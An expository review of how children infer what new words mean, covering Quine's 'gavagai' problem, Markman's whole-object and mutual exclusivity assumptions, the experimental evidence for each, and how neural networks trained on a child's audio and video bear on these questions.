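# Inductive biases in word learning and whether neural networks need them

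## The problem of what a new word means

Word learning is the process by which a child connects the words she hears with the things they stand for. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* that infants begin to link words to things they see at 6 to 9 months, and that by 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average, mostly nouns. A child with so few words cannot learn new ones from definitions. She has to work out what a new word means from hearing it while many things are going on around her.

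Many developmental psychologists think children manage this because they favour some meanings over others before they have enough evidence to choose between them. Such a preference is called an inductive bias. Researchers have also tested whether artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, show the same biases, and whether they can learn words without those biases being built in.

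### Quine's rabbit

The standard illustration of the problem comes from the philosopher Quine (1960), who in *Word and Object* imagined a linguist among speakers of a language that nobody has yet translated. A rabbit scurries by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a provisional translation. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents. Suppose he assents whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise. The linguist then knows when to say "Gavagai", but not which things the term is true of. It could apply to rabbits, but it could equally apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, to the one scattered object that all rabbits make up together, or to rabbithood, the abstract property they share. Her tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, because wherever one of these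 is present, so are the others.

Pointing does not help, because a finger that points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and at a part of a rabbit. To tell these apart, the linguist would have to ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, or whether there are one or two gavagais here. But she would need the local words for "same" and "one" to ask this, and their translation is just as uncertain.

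As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine held that no fact makes one of these translations the right one, so the linguist is not missing anything she could find out. The psychological problem of word learning doesn't require so strong a conclusion. Psychologists assume that adults share a meaning for "rabbit" and ask how a child arrives at it.

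Bloom (1994), in *Possible names*, describes the problem as a child faces it. An adult points at a dog called Fido and tells a child to look at the dog. Bloom assumes that the child has picked "dog" out of the sentence and knows that it describes Fido and not the finger. The word could still mean poodle, animal, Fido himself, brown, large or tail. It could also mean the front half of the dog, or all dogs and Richard Nixon. No child would consider the last two, and a theory of word learning has to explain why.

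Someone who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past could take it to mean the animal, its ear, its fur, its running or a stage of a rabbit. (Quine's list does not include the fur or the running.) If speakers also use the word for a rabbit that is sitting still, the learner can rule out running. Comparing occasions in this way, called cross-situational learning, can remove many wrong guesses, but it can never remove the rabbit stage, because one is present whenever a rabbit is.

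### Why every learner needs a bias

Learning what a word means requires induction, because the child must go from a limited number of examples to a rule that covers new cases. Suppose there are ten objects, and a child has heard adults apply a word to three of them. The word may or may not apply to each of the other seven, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible rules consistent with what she has heard. For any one of those seven objects, 64 of the rules include it and 64 leave it out, so a learner who treats all 128 alike has no reason to apply the word to that object or to withhold it. More examples reduce the number of possible rules, but the remaining rules are still evenly split on every object that nobody has yet named.

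To break the tie, the learner needs an inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined this as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, as quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025). According to the same paper, a bias does not necessarily help the learner. A learner could, for example, be biased towards the one rule of the 128 that is wrong about all seven remaining objects.

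*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) illustrates the benefit and the risk of an inductive bias with a program that can fit only straight lines to data. Two points are enough if the true relation is a straight line, but if it is a curve such as y = x², the program will get it wrong however many points it receives.

Quine argued that a child learning to say "red" must have a "prior tendency to weight qualitative differences unequally". Otherwise, a dozen rewards for saying "red" of red things would make her no more likely to say it of a thirteenth red thing than of a blue one. He pictured this tendency as a "quality space", in which some stimulations lie closer together than others. He described how to map it by rewarding the child for saying "red" of crimson, discouraging her from saying it of yellow, and seeing whether she then uses it for pink or for orange. He also noticed that a single set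 of distances may not be enough. To learn "ball", a child must treat a red ball as closer to a green ball than to a red kerchief, and to learn "red" she must do the reverse. The shape bias, the tendency to extend an object's name to things of the same shape, concerns this choice of which similarity to use.

A child's bias is useful only if it agrees with what adults mean by their words. Sloutsky (2010), citing work by Chater and Christiansen, reports a reason to expect that it will. A language learner has to make the same guesses as other speakers, rather than discover an arbitrary fact about nature. Those speakers share her biases, and their language has adapted to those biases over generations.

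### Markman's three assumptions

In the late 1980s the Stanford psychologist Ellen Markman proposed three biases. She argued that children would never learn any words if they had to consider and reject unlimited hypotheses about each one, so they must consider only certain kinds. The whole-object assumption is that children take a new word to name a whole object, not its part, material or colour. The taxonomic assumption is that they extend the word to things of the same kind, not to things that merely go together, such as a dog and its bone. The mutual exclusivity assumption is that they expect each object to have only one name, so they take a new word to name an object whose name they don't already know.

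For a child who has no name for rabbits yet, the assumptions apply to "gavagai" as follows.

| Candidate meaning | Evidence that would count against it | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | None, if this is the right meaning | None |
| The ear | "Gavagai" used of a rabbit whose ears are out of sight | Whole-object |
| The fur | Other furry animals that speakers refuse to call "gavagai" | Whole-object |
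| Running | "Gavagai" used of a rabbit that sits still | Whole-object |
| An undetached part of a rabbit | None | Whole-object |
| A stage of a rabbit | None | Whole-object, for a child who already sees lasting objects |
| This one rabbit | "Gavagai" used of a second rabbit | Taxonomic |
| Rabbits and the carrots they eat | Carrots that speakers refuse to call "gavagai" | Taxonomic |
| Animals in general | Other animals that speakers refuse to call "gavagai" | None |

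The whole-object assumption rules out most of the wrong candidates, including the two that no sighting could remove. It works only because the child already divides what she sees into objects that last through time, which the assumption does not explain. The three assumptions also don't settle whether the word means "rabbit" or "animal", since both are kinds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Word learning*, a set of lecture slides on infant cognition, lists a further bias for this purpose, towards names at the basic level, which is the level of "dog" rather than "poodle" or "animal".

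Mutual exclusivity matters once the child knows the word "rabbit". Suppose she then hears "gavagai" while a rabbit sits beside an unfamiliar tool. Mutual exclusivity leads her to apply the new word to the tool, which also fits the whole-object assumption. Without the tool, the two assumptions conflict, because "gavagai" should name the rabbit under the whole-object assumption but cannot under mutual exclusivity. If she follows mutual exclusivity, she looks for a part or a property and may learn "ear" or "fur". If she follows the whole-object assumption, she accepts a second name for the rabbit, as she must at some point to learn "animal". The name of a particular pet poses a different problem, because she must not extend it to other things of the same kind.

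Bloom objects that the assumptions are false of most words. "Happy", "under", "water" and "nap" do not name whole objects, and "she" and "Fred" do not name kinds. Children learn many such words early. He cites a study of 45 children aged 20 months in which only about half of the nouns they knew named basic-level classes of objects. Markman answers that the assumptions are defaults, which other information can override. Bloom replies that a theory of defaults has to specify what overrides them, because otherwise it is unclear that any vocabulary a child might have could refute it. He would instead derive the constraints from grammar, proposing that children link grammatical categories such as "count noun" to abstract categories of meaning. His objection is strong against the three assumptions as a complete theory of vocabulary, but weaker against them as an account of a child's first guess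 about a new object. Bloom himself accepts that two- and three-year-olds mostly guess as Markman predicts.

### Four distinctions

The claim that a child has an inductive bias does not specify where the bias came from, how widely it applies, how strong it is or when it appears. People who argue about word learning often conflate these questions.

A bias may be innate or learned. Bias is defined in contrast to data, but the data here are only the examples of the word being learned, so experience with earlier words can supply a bias for later ones. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, developed a mathematical model of how machines can learn a bias. His learner faces many related tasks and searches for a hypothesis space, a range of possible answers, that contains good solutions to many of them. He showed that, under certain restrictions, a space that works well on enough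 training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment. Innateness is hard to define. Gross and Rey, in *Innateness*, consider the proposal that a trait is innate if it emerges across a range of environments, and object that a person's belief that she has a nose would then be innate, though presumably she learned it. The debate over words is mainly about whether children learn their biases, and Bloom argues that at least some constraints must be in place before the first word.

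A bias may also be specific to language or general. Markman and her colleagues presented their constraints as special to word learning, while Quine's quality space would operate whenever an animal forms a habit. In a later passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, Quine called a standard of similarity "in some sense innate" and denied that this counted against empiricism. A bias can therefore be innate without being specific to language.

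*How to Shift Bias*, a paper on machine learning, calls a bias exclusive if the learner never considers certain answers, and preferential if the learner ranks some answers above others but can change the ranking given enough evidence. The straight-line program has an exclusive bias. Bloom's counterexamples rule out an exclusive whole-object constraint, since a child who had one could never learn "water", but they don't rule out a preferential one.

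The age at which a bias appears does not settle whether it is innate. Gross and Rey point out that secondary sexual characteristics are innate in the ordinary sense but appear only in the course of development. Conversely, a one-year-old has had months to learn a bias from the words around her. Markman calls her three assumptions "initial" in the title of *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints*, but the chapter opens with children of about 18 months, many of whom already understand a large number of words.

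### What a neural network does

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another using many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, makes a simple adjustment to the sum and passes it to the next layer. A photograph, for example, enters the network as the colour values of its pixels. The weights typically start as random numbers, so the output is useless at first. Training reduces a measure of error, called the loss, which the designers choose. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The errors shrink over many repetitions. If the network has generalized, it also does well on examples that were not in its training data.

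An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents a word or an image. It works like a position on a map, though usually one with hundreds of dimensions, and closeness on the map stands for similarity. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **u** and **v**:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the embedding of "ball" were (2, 1), a picture at (4, 2) would score 1 and a picture at (−1, 2) would score 0. The embedding space closely resembles Quine's quality space, except that Quine had to infer the child's distances from her responses, while researchers can calculate a network's distances directly.

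Vong and colleagues connect words with things by training two networks together, one that embeds utterances and one that embeds video frames. They use contrastive learning, which draws together the embeddings of an utterance and a frame that occurred at the same time and pushes apart the embeddings of those that did not. They then give the model a forced-choice test like the ones psychologists use with children. The model receives a word and four images, and selects the image whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the word's.

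The model has inductive biases, as any learner must, even though nothing in this procedure states that words name whole objects or that each object has one name. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces these biases to a model's architecture (the arrangement of its units), the training algorithm and what the designers do with the training data. *The Technology of Outrage* adds the loss function to this list and notes that researchers may not understand all of these effects well.

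It is therefore not worth testing whether a network can learn words with no bias at all, but experiments can address two narrower questions. The first is whether a network needs biases like Markman's to learn words, or whether general-purpose learning from the kind of input a child receives is enough. The second is whether a network that starts without such biases begins to show them, for example by matching a novel word to the one object in a test that has no name yet. Answering one question does not answer the other. A network could learn many words and still treat every novel word as a possible second name for a ball. It could also acquire mutual exclusivity from its training data, in which case the bias would be a product of word learning rather than a precondition for it.

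## Whether children assume that a word names a whole object

Markman's whole-object assumption predicts how a child will extend a word she has just heard for one object. Suppose an adult holds up a copper pipe fitting shaped like a T and says "blicket". The child should agree that a plastic T is a blicket and that a handful of copper pieces is not. She should also refuse to use the word for one arm of the T, a copper-coloured sock, or the twist of the hand that screws the fitting in. Experimenters have mostly tested the predictions about materials and parts.

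### Objects and materials

In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) taught two-year-olds new words to test Quine's conjecture that children learn to tell objects from stuff only by mastering the grammar of count nouns (a cup, two cups) and mass nouns (some sand).

In an object trial, the experimenter showed the child something unfamiliar, such as the copper T, and said, "This is my blicket." The child then had to pick the blicket from two choices, a plastic T and three or four pieces of copper. In a substance trial, the experimenter arranged something like hair gel in a shape and named it. The choices were hand cream in the same shape and the hair gel in a different arrangement. A child who guessed would pick the shape match half the time.

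In one experiment, 24 children with an average age of two chose the item that matched in shape on 89% of object trials but only 32% of substance trials. Another 24 children, about seven months older, did so on 91% and 16%. The children therefore took a word for a solid thing to name that kind of object, and a word for gel or cream to name the substance. Many of the objects also differed in colour from their shape match, so a child who accepted a purple plaster kidney shape as the same thing as an orange wax one had ignored colour as well as material.

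Soja and her colleagues considered several other explanations. In their first experiment the objects had intricate shapes and the substances lay in plain blobs, so shape may have been more noticeable in the objects. They reversed this in the second experiment, which produced the numbers above, by using plain objects and arranging foam or gel in elaborate shapes. The results hardly changed. Children might also like whole objects better than pieces, so the researchers showed the same pairs to 12 other two-year-olds, without naming anything, and asked which they would like to play with. These children chose the whole object 65% of the time, which is a real preference but well below 89%.

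A harder objection is that children may take a word for a solid thing to name its shape, not the object. If "blicket" meant a shape, children should choose the match in shape equally often whether the other choice is a heap of copper pieces or a single copper object of a different shape. But they choose it less often when the other choice is a single object. When Soja had earlier used a single intact object, children of about two and a half chose the match in shape only 73% of the time, and in an experiment by Landau, Smith and Jones two-year-olds chose at chance. Soja and colleagues conclude that a two-year-old knows the word names some kind of whole object but is less sure what makes two objects the same kind. On this account, she rejects the pieces because they are not an object at all.

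The results counted against Quine's conjecture. Half the children heard grammar that indicated whether the new word named an object or a substance ("This is a blicket", "This is stad"), and they did no better than the rest. The researchers also recorded the children's speech and scored their command of count and mass nouns. Among the two-year-olds, the correlation between this score and success at separating objects from substances was 0.06 in the first experiment and 0.04 in the second.

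### Objects and their parts

Unlike those trials, a study by Hollich, Golinkoff and Hirsh-Pasek offered the child a part. Purdue News described the study, which tested 48 infants aged 12 and 19 months, in *Young toddlers think in terms of the whole object, not just parts* (2007). The researchers made wooden objects that separated into two pieces, either of which could pass for an object by itself. One piece had bright colours and geometric patterns to attract the infants. After the infants heard a novel word for the joined object, the researchers asked for it by name and measured how long the infants looked at the whole and at one of the pieces.

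Infants of both ages looked longer at the whole, whether the researchers paired it with the attractive piece or the dull one. Hollich had expected infants to attach the word to the attractive piece. Infants who had done so would have had no reason to look longer at the whole than at that piece, because the whole contained it too. The infants also weren't just looking at the larger thing because they liked it, since they looked equally at both when the researchers asked for a different novel word or had played neutral audio instead of a name during training.

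However, infants do not always attend to the whole object when they hear a word. In *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, Althaus and Mareschal (2014) tracked the eyes of 12-month-olds who saw a series of objects from one category. Only the infants who heard a name for the objects quickly focused on the part the objects shared. This is compatible with Hollich's result, since an infant may study the handles of several cups to learn what "cup" applies to. But it means that where an infant looks while hearing a word is a poor guide to what she thinks the word means.

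Markman and Wachtel (1988) varied whether children already had a name for the object. As *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* summarizes the experiments, three-year-olds who heard a novel word for an unfamiliar object took it as the object's name. When the only object present was familiar, they tended to take the word as the name of a part or an attribute instead. Three-year-olds can therefore consider parts and attributes, and they take a novel word to name a whole unfamiliar object because they don't yet have a name for it.

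Recent infant research has mostly taken the whole-object assumption for granted. *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects* (2021) tests whether infants can learn a name for something hidden, but the choices were whole objects. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) is about how infants select the named object from a cluttered natural scene, and it also treats objects as the candidates. Neither design could show whether an infant had attached the word to a handle or a colour. The direct evidence for infants around their first birthday still comes largely from Hollich's 48 participants.

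### How children learn words for parts and materials

Children do learn words like "ear" and "wood", which don't name whole objects, so they must sometimes set the assumption aside. Markman and Wachtel's result suggests that mutual exclusivity is one way they do so, because it leads a child who already knows an object's name to take a second word as the name of a part.

This cannot be the only way children learn words for parts, since they learn some of them very early. Tincoff and Jusczyk found that six-month-olds who heard "hand" or "feet" looked at the matching video. It may help that a hand moves more independently than most parts and that a video can show it by itself. Even so, a strict rule against part names would have prevented the infants from learning these words.

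Adults also give children a good deal of help. In *Acquisition in the Course of Conversation*, Clark describes adults relating a new word to one the child knows, with phrases such as "is a part of" or "is a kind of", and reports that children of two and younger make use of this. Hollich advises parents to point at the part while naming it. *Comparison Facilitates Children's Learning of Names for Parts* reports three studies with 227 preschool children, who found a common part more easily in two very similar objects than in two dissimilar ones. After extending the part's name to a similar object, they were better able to extend it to a dissimilar one. Similar objects are easier to line up, so the child can see which parts correspond.

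Two-year-olds name non-solid substances but rarely solid materials, which fits the whole-object assumption. Soja and her colleagues recorded no words for solid materials, such as "metal" or "plastic", from the two-year-olds in either experiment. Four of the 24 older children said "wood", six times in all. Yet more than half of the different mass nouns that the two-year-olds used were names for non-solid substances, including some that were not foods, such as "sand" and "toothpaste". A child who hears "wood" usually has an object in front of her that the word could name, such as a table or a spoon, while a child who hears "sand" does not. Parents may also say "sand" more often than "plastic", and the recordings of the children cannot separate these two explanations.

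Later, children use grammar to work out what a word means. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) discusses experiments by Landau, Jones and Smith in which three-year-olds extended a novel count noun by shape but a novel adjective by colour or texture. Verbs can similarly direct a child to actions. Naigles found that even young two-year-olds use the grammar of a sentence to narrow down what a verb means. So by age two or three, the whole-object assumption applies at most to nouns.

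Bloom and Kelemen (1995) develop Bloom's objection that too many words, including nouns, do not fit the assumption. They propose that children have a more abstract notion of an "individual", which is anything that counts as one thing, and that they use grammar to work out whether a word names a kind of individual. A cup, a family and a party are all individuals in this sense. This account covers far more of the vocabulary, but it does not explain why a child who sees a new cup picks the cup as the individual and not its handle. Grammar also cannot explain the choices of Soja's two-year-olds, because they ignored it.

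### A rule about words, or a way of seeing

The experiments so far establish a preference for whole objects but do not explain it. Markman proposes that it is a constraint on how children interpret words. It could instead come from how infants see the world before they know any words, in which case it would not be a fact about language.

The case for perception rests on work by Spelke and others on what infants treat as an object. As Soja and her colleagues summarize it, an object for an infant is a body with these properties:

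- It is cohesive, so it stays connected as it moves.
- It is bounded, so it keeps its edges when it touches something else.
- It moves as a whole, separately from other objects, along a continuous path.
- It is solid, so it can move only through unoccupied space.

Sand and water fail the first two conditions, because they scatter and merge. The arm of a T fails the third, because it doesn't move independently of the rest. Xu's *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* describes how infants use such cues when it isn't obvious whether something is one object or two, as with a toy duck sitting on a toy car. Kellman and Spelke (1983) found that four-month-old infants decide whether visible parts belong to one object by how the parts move relative to each other.

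Children may attach words to whole objects because their visual system has already divided the scene into whole objects. MIT OpenCourseWare presents this possibility and derives the prediction that children will extend a name to the object and not to a part or property. A constraint on word learning predicts the same thing, so Hollich's main result cannot show which explanation is right. The two pieces he used were connected, and an infant may well have seen them as a single object.

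A task without words can test whether perception alone leads children to group things as objects. If it does, they should group them that way whether or not they hear a name. Imai and Mazuka (2007), in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, showed four-year-olds an item without naming it and asked which of two others was "the same as this", one matching in shape and the other in material. The items were complex objects (manufactured things such as a lemon juicer), simple objects (lumps of wax or cork in plain shapes) and substances (such as sand). In a separate study, they named the items for English-speaking children, using either a count noun or a mass noun.

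| Four-year-olds | Complex objects, % choosing shape | Simple objects, % choosing shape | Substances, % choosing shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers, no word | 57 | 45 | 32 |
| English speakers, count noun | 89 | 84 | 41 |
| English speakers, mass noun | 59 | 46 | 20 |
| Japanese speakers, no word | 63 | 30 | 9 |

When they heard no word, English-speaking children chose the second lemon juicer over a piece of porcelain only slightly more often than chance. When they heard a count noun, they chose it nine times in ten. When they heard a mass noun, they chose it about as often as with no word. Soja found that mass nouns had no such effect on two-year-olds' choices for objects, so children seem to learn this use of grammar between age two and the age of the children tested here. The groups that heard no word had only 14 children each and varied a lot, but the difference is large.

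Lin and Dillon (2024), in *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees*, found a similar preference for objects when the word could instead have named a place. Three- and four-year-olds saw a picture of an oddly shaped room with a block in it and heard "Here is a blicket!" Asked for another blicket, they favoured a picture with the same block over one with the same room. When they only had to match pictures, they showed no such clear bias. Adults favoured the block in both tasks.

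These results are evidence that perception isn't the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. A child may see the juicer as an object and still think it is "the same" as other porcelain. She needs a further reason to connect names with objects, and Markman's assumption provides one. Since that assumption also requires a scene already divided into objects, the most plausible reading is that vision supplies the candidate referents and the child uses an expectation about names to choose among them.

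Perception also helps to explain the substance trials. Rips and Hespos (2015) review experiments in which infants anticipate the distinctive behaviour of non-solid substances. A child who already knows that gel does not hold together has reason to treat a word for gel differently. However, seeing a bounded body is different from grasping its overall shape. Pereira and Smith found that less advanced toddlers recognize things from individual features and parts, and that children who can say more object names are better at recognizing things by their overall shape.

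### Whether the expectation is a habit

A child could have learned to expect nouns to name objects from the nouns she already knows. If most of her first nouns name objects, she could reasonably guess that the next one does too. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2003) similarly argue that learning a language shapes how children distinguish objects from substances.

Japanese offers a test of one version, because its grammar does not separate count nouns from mass nouns. If English grammar taught children the distinction, Japanese children should lack it. In *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, Imai and Gentner (1997) compared English and Japanese speakers in four age groups: early two-year-olds, late two-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. They used the same three kinds of material as the later study without words, and named each item without revealing whether the noun was count or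 mass.

In both languages and at every age, speakers treated complex objects differently from substances. Japanese two-year-olds therefore draw the distinction without help from count and mass nouns. Speakers of the two languages differed on simple objects, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax. English speakers extended the word by shape, Japanese children split about evenly between shape and material, and Japanese adults favoured material. For substances, Japanese speakers chose material, while English speakers had no clear preference, a weaker result than Soja had found with English-speaking children.

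So the language a child hears influences what she takes a word to mean, but mainly when the thing being named is ambiguous. A lump of wax could be an object or a piece of stuff, and English seems to make its speakers more likely to treat it as an object. Language has less influence with a lemon juicer, which is more clearly an object. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross-Linguistically* adds evidence from Mandarin, which also lacks count and mass grammar. Mandarin speakers agreed with English speakers that if something counts as an individual, it does not remain the same thing when its structure is rearranged.

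The comparison is much weaker evidence against the idea that children learn the expectation as a habit from their vocabulary. Japanese children also learn names for cups and balls, and could form the expectation from those. The infants in Hollich's study are the best evidence against such a habit because they were so young, but even they were not new to words, since Purdue News puts the average 12-month-old's comprehension at 65 to 110 words. Children would need to know some object names before they could form the habit, and the way infants perceive objects could explain how they learn those first names. Ruling out the habit would require evidence that infants show the preference before they understand more than a handful of names.

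## Whether children assume that each object has one name

A child could use the whole-object assumption from her first word, but she can use mutual exclusivity only once she knows a name for something.

### The standard test

A researcher puts a cup and a pair of tongs in front of a child who knows the word "cup" but has no name for tongs, then says "Show me a dax" without pointing at either object. *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap* (Diesendruck and Markson, 2001) reports that when Markman and Wachtel ran this test in 1988, three-year-olds picked the object they had no name for about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

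A three-year-old might pick up the tongs just because they are new to her, so the test needs a control. In a no-label control, the researcher asks for an object without naming one. Diesendruck and Markson showed pairs of objects to 16 three-year-olds, asked "Can you give me one of them?", and kept only pairs from which children took each object about half the time.

They then repeated the test with two unfamiliar objects. The experimenter called one "a zev", said only that the other was neat, let the child play with both for about a minute, and asked for "the jop". Sixteen other children chose the unnamed object 82% of the time. These children had handled both objects, and neither was more attractive, so the fact that one already had a name must have affected their choice.

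Psychologists use "mutual exclusivity" for both this choice and one explanation of it. In *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect*, Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two by calling the choice the "mutual exclusivity effect", whatever its cause.

### When the effect appears and how it grows

Looking is often a more sensitive measure than reaching or pointing, so researchers use it with infants. In *The development of a word-learning strategy*, Halberda (2003) showed 37 infants aged 14 to 17 months a toy car on one screen and a phototube, an unfamiliar electronic part, on another. After three seconds of silence, a recorded voice said something like "Look at that dax." Halberda compared where the infants looked during the next four seconds with where they had looked during the silence.

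Infants at every age looked more at the car when they heard "car". When they heard "dax", the 17-month-olds looked more at the phototube, and the 16-month-olds did not change where they looked. The 14-month-olds looked more at the car, the reverse of the usual effect. A liking for cars cannot explain this, because eleven other 14-month-olds heard "Look at that", with no noun, and their looking didn't shift.

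Halberda concluded that children learn their first words without mutual exclusivity, but younger infants may be able to use it with some help. Pomiechowska, Bródy and colleagues (2021), in *Twelve-month-olds disambiguate new words using mutual-exclusivity inferences*, suspected that a one-year-old who sees a ball does not automatically think of the word "ball", and so cannot use that name to rule the ball out. In their experiments, a picture of a pointing hand appeared above the familiar object before a voice asked for "the moxi". The share of time infants spent looking at the familiar object then fell by 11 percentage points in an English experiment and 16 in a Hungarian one. It stayed about the same when the object moved up and down by itself, or when nothing drew attention to it.

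Each experiment had only 20 infants, and pointing may have helped simply by showing them that the voice was talking about the pictures, since many infants failed to respond even to familiar words without it. However, results from the ten Hungarian infants who saw the trials with pointing first favour the researchers' account. In the later trials without pointing, these infants recognized the familiar words but still did not look more at the novel object when they heard a novel word.

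The effect is much stronger in older children. Lewis and colleagues combined 146 results from 48 papers, using a measure called Cohen's d, which expresses how far children's average choice lies above chance in units of the standard deviation. The overall effect was 1.27, which is very large for experimental psychology. For typically developing children who chose between a familiar and a novel object it was 1.37, and the best-fitting curve was:

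d = −5.69 + 2.08 × ln(age in months)

The estimated effect is about 0.2 at 17 months, 0.9 at two years and 1.8 at three. Some of the rise may come from differences in method, since researchers tend to track younger children's eye movements and ask older children to point.

Lewis and colleagues also tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet, where a cartoon fox asked for objects with rare names, such as a funnel. The children chose the novel object over a familiar one 84% of the time. Those who scored higher on a short vocabulary test chose it more often, and age did not improve the prediction after controlling for vocabulary.

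This is only a correlation, so in a separate experiment the researchers varied how well children knew a name. An experimenter named one novel object once, twice or three times, then asked for something with a different name. Among 110 children aged two to four, those who had heard the first name more often were more likely to choose the other object. Children therefore rule out an object more readily when they know its name well.

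Vocabulary must matter for another reason too. In the tablet study, children with larger vocabularies also did better when both objects were new and the fox had just named one of them. None of the words they knew beforehand applied to either object. They may have learned from many earlier words that an object seldom has two names, or they may have processed speech faster.

### Why children choose the unnamed object

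Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Why the child picks the tongs | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint on vocabulary | The cup has a name already, and an object has only one | The effect occurs with names but not with other information about objects |
| Inference about the speaker | Someone who wanted the cup would have said "cup" | The effect also occurs with facts, and depends on what the speaker knows |
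| Elimination by logic | The dax is the cup or the tongs, and it isn't the cup | The child considers the cup before settling on the tongs |
| Attraction to novelty | A new word goes with a new thing | The child has no need to consider the cup |
| Competition between associations | The cup is strongly linked to "cup", which leaves "dax" to the tongs | The effect grows gradually as the child hears "cup" more often |

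Some of these explanations are compatible. Elimination describes the steps of the child's reasoning, and either of the first two could explain why she rejects the cup.

Markman proposes that children assume each object has only one name. The main alternative is Clark's principle of contrast, which argues that children expect any two words to differ in meaning. This principle does not by itself rule out two names for one object, since "dog" and "animal" differ in meaning and both apply to Fido. For a child asked for something by an unfamiliar name to reject a cup, the child must also assume that a speaker who wanted the cup would have used its ordinary name.

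Diesendruck and Markson tested whether the effect is special to names by replacing the names with facts. The experimenter said of one of two objects, "My sister gave this to me," and later asked for "the one my dog likes to play with". Both facts could be true of the same object, so a child who assumed only that each object has one name would have no reason to prefer either object. Three-year-olds still chose the other object 73% of the time, not reliably different from the 82% for names. All 16 children chose it on the first trial, before they could have picked up a habit from the task.

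Children might follow a broader rule that allows only one piece of information per object. To rule this out, the researchers used a puppet called Percy. While Percy was in his house and could not hear, the experimenter told the child a fact about one object. When Percy came out and asked for an object by a different fact, children chose at random. When he had been listening and had made clear that he knew the first fact, they chose the other object 65% of the time. If children were following a rule about objects, their choices would not have depended on whether Percy was listening.

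In the test with names, Percy's absence made little difference, and children chose the unnamed object 78% of the time. But only 3 of the 16 children said Percy did not know the names. Diesendruck and Markson suggest that children expect everyone who speaks a language to know its words. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if children ignored Percy's knowledge and relied on their own.

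Srinivasan and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in 2019, in experiments described in *The role of epistemic reasoning in mutual exclusivity inferences* (Le and Barner, 2026). While Percy was away, an experimenter and the child made up a name for an object, so he couldn't have known it. When he asked for something by another new name, children and adults still generally chose the other object, even if they said he did not know the first name.

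Le and Barner point out that the unnamed object may still be the best guess when there are only two to choose from, so they used three and had Percy state which two he could name. While he was away, two actors taught or invented a name for one of those two. Le and Barner scored each participant from 1, for always choosing the other object Percy could name, to −1, for always choosing the one the actors had named. Adults averaged 0.68 when the actors taught the name and 0.29 when they invented it, so adults take account of what a particular speaker knows.

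The 81 children, aged three and a half to five, averaged 0.12 and −0.05. The difference was not statistically reliable, although it increased with age. Le and Barner conclude that younger children reason from their own knowledge. The scores support this only weakly, because they are so close to zero that the children hardly avoided the named object in either case. The task may have been too complicated to show how they choose between a cup and tongs.

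Studying children with autism is another way to test the speaker account, because many psychologists think these children have difficulty reasoning about other people's minds. Lewis and colleagues found an effect of 1.46 in a group that included children with autism, Down syndrome, language impairment or hearing loss. The effect was smaller than in typically developing children of the same age, but still clearly present. This suggests that the effect doesn't require sophisticated social reasoning, though a group with such varied conditions is weak evidence about autism specifically.

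Brody, Feiman and Aravind (2024), in *Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?*, propose that children use the way a speaker talks to judge when a new word refers to a different object. Speakers can put focus on a word, marking it as a contrast with some alternative. In three experiments with 106 two-year-olds, children took a novel word to refer to a different object only when the speaker put focus on the word. Without focus, they took it to be a name for the familiar object.

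This is hard to reconcile with a standing assumption that each object has one name, because such an assumption should apply however the speaker says the sentence. In "Show me the dax", the main stress normally falls on "dax", so the usual test may unintentionally provide the cue. *A Comment on "Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?"* (Baguley, Cahoon and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the published results computationally. That makes an error in the analysis less likely, but the finding still needs to be confirmed with new children.

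### Elimination, novelty and competition

Elimination is what logicians call a disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B. Halberda (2006) developed this account further and reports that preschoolers and adults look at the familiar object and reject it before settling on the novel one. A child who was simply attracted to novelty would not need to reject the familiar object first.

Halberda interprets the 14-month-olds' mistake in the same way. They may have looked at the car to check whether it could be the dax, then run out of time or failed to take the last step. If they had tried to match a new word to a new thing and failed to decide, they should have kept looking at both objects. Halberda also describes a rival explanation, that hearing any name makes a young infant look at a familiar object. A researcher could test this by saying "ball" while showing the car and the phototube.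 If infants looked at the car, their mistake with "dax" would not be evidence of logic.

Two further results count against the idea that children are simply attracted to novelty. In Diesendruck and Markson's study, the child had played with both objects, so they were equally new to her, but she still chose the one without a name. In Pomiechowska's experiments, the unfamiliar object was equally unfamiliar with and without pointing, yet infants turned to it only after pointing. Golinkoff, Mervis and colleagues proposed a subtler version of the account that avoids the first problem, in which children match new words to things that have no name, whether or not those things are new. This is close to Markman's proposal, but it doesn't require the child to reject the cup.

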